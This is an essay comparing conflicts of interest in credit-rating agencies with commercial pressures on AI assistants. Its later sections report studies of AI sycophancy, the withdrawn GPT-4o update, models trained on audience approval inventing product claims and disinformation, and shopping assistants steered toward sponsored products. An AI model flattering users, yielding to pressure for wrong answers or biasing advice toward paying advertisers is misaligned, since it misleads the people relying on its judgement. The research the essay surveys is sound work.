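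*Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) followed an investor-paid agency before and after the SEC recognized it. If selling regulatory licences makes an agency slow, recognition should have made this agency's ratings more like those of an issuer-paid competitor. Its ratings remained timelier than the competitor's and continued to respond more evenly to good and bad news. Bruno and colleagues concluded that the source of an agency's income affects its ratings more than official recognition does.

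A later comparison is less favourable to the investor-pays model. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared corporate ratings from Egan-Jones, a subscriber-paid agency, with those from three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it was more likely to reverse a change.

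The answer therefore depends partly on which agencies are compared. Rapid Ratings and Egan-Jones differ from their larger competitors in their models and staff as well as in who pays them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of payment. Investor-paid agencies' advantage in speed may also have shrunk. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) found that their lead over issuer-paid agencies was weaker after American reforms between 2002 and 2006.

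Investor-paid ratings may also help by putting pressure on other agencies. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, used data on 588 companies from 1999 to 2011 to examine how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014), Xia estimated each company's chance of default with a standard model and found that S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in that risk. The market also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that they contained more news for share and bond investors.

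S&P had other reasons to improve during those years, including criticism for missing Enron's collapse in 2001. But it seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. A general improvement would not follow that pattern, and if S&P had simply copied Egan-Jones's information, it should have raised ratings too. Xia attributes the pattern to S&P becoming more worried about its reputation.

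This contrasts with the evidence that Fitch's growth made corporate ratings less informative. Fitch could win a company's business with a generous rating. Egan-Jones earned nothing from the companies it rated, but could attract subscribers by warning them before S&P did. A new agency's effect on ratings may therefore depend on what it gains by disagreeing with the others.

### What subscribers want

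Subscribers have their own interests. An investor who owns a bond (a long position) gains from a high rating, while one who has bet on a fall in its price (a short position) gains from a low one. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. The firm had claimed not to know whether clients held long or short positions, but at least three times someone had passed this information to Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst. The case did not establish that he had changed a rating.

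*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Tang, Peytcheva and Li, 2018) reports an experiment in which graduate business students played analysts and rated two companies after receiving the output of a rating model. They gave higher ratings when an important client owned a stake in the company and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. The students had no professional reputation to protect, so the experiment shows that a client's interests can bias ratings but doesn't measure how strongly they affect real agencies.

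Capital rules give insurers a clearer reason to want high ratings. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) found that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurers traditionally bought. This supports the view that changing who pays will not help much when the new payer also wants a high rating.

Subscription agencies also struggle to collect enough money. Suppose a rating costs $500,000 to produce and would save each of 50 investors $30,000. Together they would gain $1.5 million, and 17 of them could cover the cost by paying $30,000 each. But if investors can learn the rating from the bond's price or from a colleague, each would rather let someone else subscribe. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between the two kinds of agency. In the model, investor-paid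 ratings are more accurate, but free-riding is one reason they cannot dominate the market. Investor-paid agencies also duplicate work that issuer-paid agencies have done, which leaves society worse off overall.

### How payment affects effort

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, which does not rely on dishonesty, an agency has to work to find out whether a project is good, but nobody else can observe how hard it works. Its fees can therefore depend only on the rating it gives and on how the project performs. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh compared what happens when the seller orders the rating with what happens when investors do.

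"Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?" finds that the agency works harder, and so makes fewer errors, when investors order the rating than when sellers do. But investors also order more ratings than sellers do, including some that aren't worth their cost.

A simplified example shows why neither arrangement is always better. Suppose some projects are doubtful enough to be worth the cost of a rating, and the rest are clear enough not to need one. A rating of a doubtful project is worth $4 million after costs if investors order it and $3 million if the seller does. Investors also order ratings of all the clear projects, wasting $500,000 on each. Sellers order none of those, but they order ratings for only three quarters of the doubtful projects.

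| Projects | Net gain if investors order | Net gain if sellers order |
|---|---|---|
| 40 doubtful, 60 clear | $130 million | $90 million |
| 20 doubtful, 80 clear | $40 million | $45 million |

On this reasoning, investor-pays should do best when buyers are very unsure about what they are buying. That may favour investor-pays for CDOs, but the model leaves out rating shopping and sellers who know more than others about what they are selling, both of which were features of the CDO market.

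The model may also explain why agencies are slow to correct mistakes. The strongest way to reward a careful first rating is to pay the agency only if its later rating agrees and the project performs as predicted. But an agency that has made a mistake then earns little by reviewing its rating, even when investors are the ones paying.

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the American think tank PPI, argues that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among RMBS and CDOs, higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years. That shows the ratings contained information, but it is a weak defence of their accuracy, because the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs lost more than half their value, even though they lost less than the lower grades.

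### Reforms after 2008

Most of the reforms left the issuer-pays model in place. In 2009 the SEC amended its Rule 17g-5 to require a bank that hired an agency to rate a structured security to offer other recognized agencies the same data. A competitor could then publish its own rating, which might show that the paid rating was too generous. Few unsolicited ratings followed. An agency that rates a security uninvited has to cover the cost itself and may offend a bank it hopes to have as a client.

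The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, also tried to make agencies more careful. According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, the law required the SEC to set standards for analysts' training and competence. Agencies had to name the five assumptions that would most affect a rating if wrong. Such a list might have drawn attention to house prices in 2006, but investors would still have had to judge how likely prices were to fall.

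The same law required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. This reduced the regulatory value of a high grade for banks, but funds could still use ratings in their investment mandates, and state insurance regulators continued to rely on ratings.

Senator Al Franken proposed a larger change. Under his amendment, sellers of structured securities would still have paid for ratings, but a board under the SEC would have chosen the agency for the first rating. A bank could not have threatened to take that work to a more lenient competitor. The Senate approved the amendment in May 2010, but the final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but did not adopt the plan. Ivey (2020), in *Issuer-Pays Ratings Model a Problem with No Solution*, reported that the SEC still faced pressure to deal with rating shopping,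 and that the big agencies did not want to abandon issuer-pays.

Assigning agencies to deals would remove one reason for them to be lenient, but would not necessarily give them a reason to be accurate. If the board assigned work at random, a careless agency would get as much as a careful one. If it rewarded past accuracy, it might have to wait years for enough defaults to measure it. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that ratings have been inflated because issuers can choose their agency, but argues that removing this incentive would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

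The European Union introduced its reforms in three stages. Rules on conflicts of interest and rating methods came in 2009, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) began supervising the agencies in 2011. From 2013, sellers of structured securities had to obtain at least two ratings and disclose more about the assets. Agencies also had to send ESMA their ratings for a public website, except for ratings that investors had paid for.

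The two-rating rule had a limited effect because many securities already had two ratings. National authorities were responsible for penalties, and enforcement was uneven. *Regulating rating agencies*, by Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, found that European reforms made ratings of financial institutions more conservative without improving their quality. An agency under closer supervision may prefer to rate too harshly, since regulators are less likely to blame it for that than for rating too generously.

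### Catering and shopping after the European reforms

Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, looked for effects of these reforms in the prices of 12,469 asset-backed tranches issued in seven European countries between 1998 and 2018. They compared the spreads at issue on tranches from 1998 to 2007 with those on tranches from 2014 to 2018. They left out 2008 to 2013 because the crisis had disrupted the market and the rules were still changing.

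Investors who suspect shopping should demand more interest from tranches with few ratings. Karimov and colleagues also reasoned that investors who suspect catering should demand more when the agencies' ratings match. The table converts their estimates, which adjust for grade, issuer and other differences, into percentages.

| Comparison | Spread, 1998–2007 | Spread, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three ratings, against one | 19% lower | no significant difference |
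| Three ratings, against two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Matching ratings, against differing ratings | 19% higher | no significant difference |

The extra interest on matching ratings had disappeared by the later period, but the advantage of a third rating remained. Karimov and colleagues concluded that signs of catering had faded but signs of shopping persisted, and they cite a similar result from a smaller study of American CDOs. Requiring two ratings can't prevent a seller from hiding a third. The agencies also agreed less often after the reforms, on about 75% of tranches, down from about 85% in the boom.

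The evidence on catering is weaker than the table suggests. When Karimov and colleagues instead compared similar tranches, matching ratings had no significant effect on spreads in either period, and the two estimates were almost the same, at about 0.09 and 0.08 percentage points. But this method also had problems. After 2013, it showed tranches with several ratings paying over a percentage point more than those with one, which is hard to reconcile with the first set of results.

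Agreement between agencies is also an ambiguous sign. In a study by He and colleagues, American investors before 2008 demanded more interest when agencies disagreed about lower-rated tranches, the opposite of the European result. The test also provides little evidence about AAA tranches, because Karimov and colleagues classified a tranche as AAA by its average rating. All its agencies must therefore have rated it AAA, which left no disagreements to compare.

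Spreads measure investors' suspicions about agencies rather than the agencies' conduct. Even if investors did become less worried about catering, the reforms may not have been the reason. Karimov and colleagues acknowledge that the crisis alone could have made everyone more cautious.

### Private ratings for insurers

The dispute over who pays has returned with the growth of private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other lenders make outside the public bond markets. Many of these loans have private ratings, the SEC's term for ratings that an agency gives to an issuer or a limited number of others without publishing them (Callahan, 2025, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*).

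American life insurers are among the main buyers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, generally converts an agency's rating into its own risk category automatically, and the category determines how much capital the insurer needs. According to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026), agency ratings determined the categories of more than 152,000 securities in 2024.

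Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi studied the filings of 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. Swedroe, in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, reports that the insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion to $481 billion over this period, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bonds. Three smaller agencies, Egan-Jones, KBRA (formerly Kroll) and DBRS Morningstar, supplied about 86% of the private ratings by exposure. KBRA and DBRS Morningstar had also won much of the mortgage business after the crisis.

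Li and colleagues found that, among bonds with the same grade, insurers were about twice as likely to write down a privately rated one for credit losses within a year. The gap was larger among bonds from the same issuer, which makes it harder to attribute to the kind of company that uses private ratings. They estimated that lowering the private ratings by two notches would have raised the insurers' required capital by an average of $4.5 billion a year from 2021 to 2025.

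The study also found that when bonds moved from the regulator's own assessment to a private rating, upgrades were more than four times as common as downgrades, according to Institutional Investor. Insurers may have moved bonds whose prospects had improved, but the later write-downs make a general improvement less likely. Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) noted in June that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

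Alejandro Drexler and Andy Polacek of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago used bond prices to study the question. A privately rated bond may pay more interest because it is riskier than its grade implies or because it is harder to sell. Swedroe's *Market Knows Best* explains that they used later defaults to measure the risk, and the sensitivity of prices to trading volume to measure how hard the bonds were to sell. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports their estimate that privately rated bonds were on average about three notches riskier than publicly rated bonds with equivalent grades.

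*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025) reports a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favourable ratings. Egan-Jones, which researchers had used as an example of an investor-paid agency, is now part of the dispute over private credit ratings. It called itself a leading provider of them in a press release (Egan-Jones, 2026).

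Realtid, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or roughly one per analyst every two working days. Sean Egan attributed the pace to investment in technology, including AI, and said the agency brought competition to a market that three firms dominated. He also questioned his competitors' accuracy, citing the bankruptcy of the lender Tricolor, whose debt had held investment-grade ratings. His competitors' mistakes don't show that his own ratings are right. The investment firms Apollo, Blue Owl and Carlyle have said in fund documents that they do not accept Egan-Jones ratings.

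Others dispute how much danger the ratings pose. *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, a paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, put private credit at about 6% of life insurers' general-account assets, which back the insurers' own promises to policyholders. It called that share "material, but modest". Drexler and Polacek put privately rated bonds at about 8% of the same assets. Both figures are lower than 12.2% partly because they are shares of all general-account assets, not of bonds alone. Particular insurers could still have large holdings even if the average is modest.

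Regulators have moved slowly. CeFPro's *Private credit risks spark clash between regulators and insurers* (2026) reports that the NAIC withdrew a report that had found widespread inflation in private ratings. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its valuation office the power to challenge ratings it considers unreasonable. This was due to take effect in January 2026 but has been delayed, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*, which calls for a more balanced view of the review process. The NAIC discussed private credit with the US Treasury secretary in May. The NAIC's *State Insurance Regulators Share Coordinated Work to Oversee Markets* (2026) describes the meeting as a chance to show how the states were already coordinating their oversight.

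The NAIC has also drafted a framework for checking the agencies themselves, which would focus on the ratings that matter most to insurers' balance sheets. Comments on the revised draft closed on October 26, 2026, and the working group hoped to complete it by the end of the year. A private rating from any SEC-recognized agency can still determine how much capital an insurer holds.

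## Whether AI developers face the same pressure to please clients

Rating agencies were under pressure to please sellers because sellers paid for opinions that other people relied on. AI assistants also give opinions, on business plans, contracts, quarrels and purchases, but the person who pays is often the one who relies on the opinion. The table compares a rated bond with three ways of paying for AI advice.

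| Case | Who pays | What the adviser judges | Who relies on the verdict | Does it match issuer-pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rated bond | the bank selling it | the bank's bond | investors | yes |
| A person paying for advice on their own plan | that person | that person's plan | that person | no |
| A firm paying for AI advice that its board or lenders rely on | the firm, through its managers | the managers' plan | the board or lenders | yes |
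| An assistant funded by advertisers | advertisers | products, including the advertisers' own | the user | only if advertisers can affect the answers |

A person who pays for advice on their own business plan is more like a ratings subscriber who already owns the bond than one choosing between two bonds. The subscriber who is still choosing has no reason to hope for a particular answer, but the bond's owner would like it rated highly, and the plan's author usually wants a favourable answer too. AI developers therefore have a commercial incentive towards sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

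Whether sycophancy is profitable depends on how often users trace a bad outcome back to the advice. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about bad business plans. If it criticizes the plans, 100 annoyed users cancel their subscriptions. If it praises them, only 20 cancel, but 600 of the plans later fail. Praise loses the developer more customers than criticism only if more than 80 of those 600 people, or about 13%, blame the assistant and leave. Many will instead blame the economy or a business partner, or forget what the assistant told them.

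A firm's managers may want an AI adviser to approve a plan that their board or lenders have to judge, much like a bank seeking a good rating for a bond it is selling. But the managers have less power over the adviser, because the rating agencies depended on a few large banks, while an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users loses almost nothing when one leaves. The developer instead faces pressure from users as a group, through measures such as how many approve of an answer or come back the next day. If it trains its models on those measures, the models can become more flattering without any employee deciding to please a client.

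### Whether users prefer agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. They told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

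These figures probably overstate the appeal of sycophancy. The comparison assistant had instructions to find fault, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of being condemned. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not whether they returned.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of an assistant, which agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

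In a separate three-week study with 1,364 participants, people who had the agreeable assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people who had a neutral or challenging one did.

Both experiments compared agreeable assistants with neutral or critical ones. The results look different when the comparison is with an ordinary commercial model, which already tends to agree with its users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with none of these instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time with the objective instructions, 59.6% with none and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic ones.

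About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the objective version as less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary model on any of these measures.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that users slightly disliked extra sycophancy. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and chatted with an AI model before some of them. Making the model more sycophantic lowered its usefulness rating by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. It also made people 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same model again, though this result was only weakly significant. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made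 them 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same model again, so improving the model mattered much more to users than adding flattery.

These results are compatible if users dislike an assistant much more candid than they are used to but gain little from one that flatters them more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of agreement users like. If so, competition is more likely to preserve the present level of sycophancy than to keep raising it. A developer that made its assistant as candid as Naveed and Fain's objective version would risk lower ratings. However, all of this evidence comes from experiments, none of which followed paying customers as they moved between rival products.

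### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest example from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

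Changing the weights given to accuracy and approval can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a critical answer scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the critical answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

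The release finished on April 25. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

S&P let the likely effect on its business influence decisions about its CDO model, and OpenAI similarly let signs of customer approval outweigh the doubts of its own experts. But OpenAI describes this as a mistake about what the approval meant, not a decision to sacrifice accuracy for revenue. The company's own account is not enough to establish what part commercial motives played.

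OpenAI reversed the update within days, while the agencies' errors lasted for years. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations, but investors had no comparable sign that a AAA grade was too generous. The complaints don't show that most users objected, however. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, so even a very small share could have produced many complaints.

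According to the Associated Press (2026), OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had found that sycophancy was a general behaviour of AI assistants, and thought people's preference for sycophantic answers was probably part of the cause.

### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly on an audience's approval. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

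In the sales market, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou trained the writing model on whichever pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful claims.

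The table shows the results of the second version. A model as persuasive as the original would win 50% of their contests.

| Market | Model | Contests won against the original model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
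| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training, the model wrote that the case was soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

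El and Zou call this pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning sacrificing good behaviour for competitive success. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, and both models produced more disinformation in elections.

The sales results are much less convincing. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is the rise in Llama's rate of misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and its results for the original model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the rise could easily be noise. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by a larger percentage, but its pitches hardly became more persuasive. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

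The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they gave the customers and voters demographic profiles instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

Real people found the trained model more persuasive, preferring its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result for Llama. This supports using simulated customers to measure persuasion, but it doesn't show how people would react after discovering that the case was not silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

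The experiment is only a partial guide to AI advisers because the models wrote on behalf of sellers and candidates, not for someone who had asked for advice. El and Zou also did not vary the number of competing companies, so their results don't show whether more competition makes models less honest. They do show that training on approval can increase false claims even when nobody asks for them. The GPT-4o update also used approval as a training signal, in the form of thumbs-up ratings.

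### Advertising in assistants

Advertising moves AI assistants closer to the issuer-pays model, because the money comes from companies with products to sell. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cited an early 2025 estimate that only about 5% of users paid. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called advertising a "last resort" and warned that it could undermine trust, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI to test ads in ChatGPT, hoping for more revenue*. Google had already begun adding ads to its AI products.

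ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave the total number of countries as 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave it as 83.

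With more than a billion people using ChatGPT every week, $1 billion is still less than a dollar per user a year, compared with $96 for a year of Go. Most users pay nothing, though, so advertising may be the main way to earn money from them.

OpenAI says that advertisements in ChatGPT are clearly labelled, appear below the answers, do not influence them and stay away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. If OpenAI keeps to this, advertisers cannot buy a favourable answer. S&P's record with a similar promise is a reason to check whether OpenAI keeps its own, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken it.

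Advertising can affect an assistant even if no advertiser influences what it recommends. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model uses several turns of a conversation to infer what the user wants, and that the system auctions the advertising space. Under a flat subscription, an extra conversation uses computing power and brings in no more money. With advertising, it may bring in revenue, so the developer has a stronger reason to keep users talking. If people talk longer to an assistant that agrees with them, advertising rewards sycophancy.

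An assistant could also favour an advertiser through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a simulated shopping assistant on 40 cases, in 16 of which the sponsored product was the best choice. After a neutral question about the shopper's needs, the assistant chose the sponsored product in exactly those 16 cases. After a question aimed at favouring the sponsored product, it chose that product in 28 cases, and all 12 extra choices were worse for the shopper. The recommendations still looked consistent with the shopper's answers, so a real customer might have had trouble noticing the bias. The test involved no human shoppers and no commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, but it shows that labelling advertisements would not be enough to rule out commercial influence.

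### Why the pressure may be weaker than it was on the agencies

Users can often check an assistant's work. If it writes a spreadsheet formula that gives the wrong total, the user may find out within minutes and will know what caused the mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 business plans, praise was profitable because few people blamed the assistant for a failure that came much later. If half of the 600 people whose plans failed had blamed it, praise would have lost the developer 320 customers instead of 100.

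Companies that use AI models for programming or bookkeeping have a reason to pay for accuracy, since they bear the losses from errors. Ordinary users also seem to value correct answers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more likely to want an AI conversation when the task had a correct answer, and less likely when it was a moral decision. A developer that made its models sycophantic about everything could lose this business, but it could instead try to make them accurate about code and agreeable about personal problems.

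Users can also compare assistants by putting the same question to a second one at little or no cost, whereas a bank had to pay for another rating. This pushes developers to give better answers only if users can recognize them. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the sycophantic assistant as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. When users can't quickly test the answers, they may pick the more pleasant one.

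Some users recognize flattery and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped having conversations with AI models and used them only for practical tasks. Others believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to attract subscribers. But people can notice sycophancy without losing trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI adviser or another person. They judged the AI advisers more sycophantic than the human ones, but also more trustworthy. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave.

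Sycophantic advice may also do less damage than an inflated rating because it comes with reasons. A AAA grade came with no arguments against buying the bond. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the ordinary model's arguments supported what the user already wanted to do, and 38% did not. On average, the conversations moved people away from their first inclination and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, supporting arguments rose to 77% and most of that movement disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that the effects could be worse in matters closer to a person's identity, and Cheng and colleagues did find worse effects in their study of personal conflicts.

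Developers have started to test their own models for sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a launch over a model's behaviour. In December 2025 Anthropic described its latest models as "the least sycophantic of any to date", the Associated Press reported. Published tests let developers compete on candour, but a developer that chooses its own test can pick one on which its models do well.

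Conlon and Schwardmann made the broadest independent measurement, sending 60 standard messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Every model offered more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. This imbalance trended slightly upward among models released since 2024, but that could have been chance. The results are good evidence against a rapid race towards flattery, at least up to May 2026, when they finished the paper. Naveed and Fain's later results cover only GPT-5.4-mini.

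Comparative tests suggest that developers still have a choice about how sycophantic their assistants are. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit in which five assistants were asked more than 40,000 questions about films and novels, then nudged towards false answers. Anthropic's Claude resisted best, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were in the middle, and Google's Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehoods nearly half the time. Tom's Guide also found Gemini the most agreeable of three assistants, but its test used only five prompts. Such large differences would be surprising if commercial pressure forced every developer to the same level of sycophancy. The differences may not last if users move to the more agreeable products.

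### Asking several assistants until one agrees

A user who dislikes an assistant's answer can ask another assistant, much as a bank could take a deal to another agency. Suppose each assistant has a 30% chance of endorsing a bad plan, and their errors are independent. Someone who asks up to three assistants has a 66% chance of finding one that approves. With ten, the chance is 97%. Sycophancy shortens the search because the first assistant is more likely to agree.

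The user may not have to switch assistants, because one that gives way under pressure can replace its own unfavourable opinion with a favourable one. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that repeated objections often get an ordinary model to change its answer.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people shop for AI advice in this way. The closest evidence is Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that a majority preferred the agreeable version after trying all three, but those participants were choosing a style of conversation, not looking for approval of a plan. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), the researcher Oleg Urminsky says people often search so narrowly that the results confirm what they already think. Someone who does this with an AI assistant may get the answer they want from the first one they try, without realizing they steered it.

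Shopping for advice on one's own plan differs from rating shopping because the user sees the unfavourable answers, even if they ignore them. Other people who rely on the advice may not see them. Suppose a finance director asks three assistants about a takeover, receives two warnings and one endorsement, and shows only the endorsement to the board. The board is then in the same position as investors who saw only a bond's most favourable ratings. It could ask for a record of every assistant consulted and every question asked, but that would not reveal questions asked through a private account. When a bank shopped for ratings, by contrast, each agency it approached knew about the enquiry.

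### Auditors paid by AI developers

The closest match to issuer-pays is an AI developer paying an auditor to test its models, while customers, governments and the public rely on the verdict. If the developer can also choose the auditor, limit its access and keep an unfavourable draft private, it has all the advantages that banks had over the rating agencies. There are few large AI developers, so losing one client could badly hurt an auditor, and a less demanding competitor could take its place. Reputation may be a weak safeguard, because a model can behave well for years before a rare failure shows that the audit missed something. None of this shows that such auditors are lenient. Testing whether they are would require a record of their verdicts and of what the models later did. Adapting Senator Franken's proposal for ratings could reduce the pressure. Developers would still pay for audits,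 but an independent board would choose the auditor. The board would still have to tell careful auditors from careless ones before a failure occurred.

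## Whether several AI advisers would check one another

A biased AI adviser may do little harm if its competitors are biased in other directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem based on this idea, which is the strongest case for expecting competition to produce good advice. The theorem is about advisers' incentives. Whether competition also protects against honest mistakes needs separate evidence, because advisers with opposed interests can still share a false belief.

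### When biases cancel

In the model, a user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that the AI providers know more about than she does. Each outcome has a value to her between 0 and 1, and a value on the same scale to each provider. No provider has to share her goals. The theorem requires only that some mixture of the providers' goals comes close to hers. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

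|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε,

where Uᵢ is the outcome's value to provider i and u is its value to the user. The constant allows for the fact that adding the same amount to every outcome changes nobody's preferences. A smaller ε means a closer match. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which only have to exist.

Collina and colleagues give the example of drug companies whose AI models advise doctors. Suppose three companies each want patients to do well, but also put an extra value of b on a prescription for their own drug. In an equal mixture of their goals, every drug gets the same bonus of b/3. Because the bonus is the same for every drug, it can be included in the constant, so ε = 0 and the mixture otherwise matches the doctor's goals exactly.

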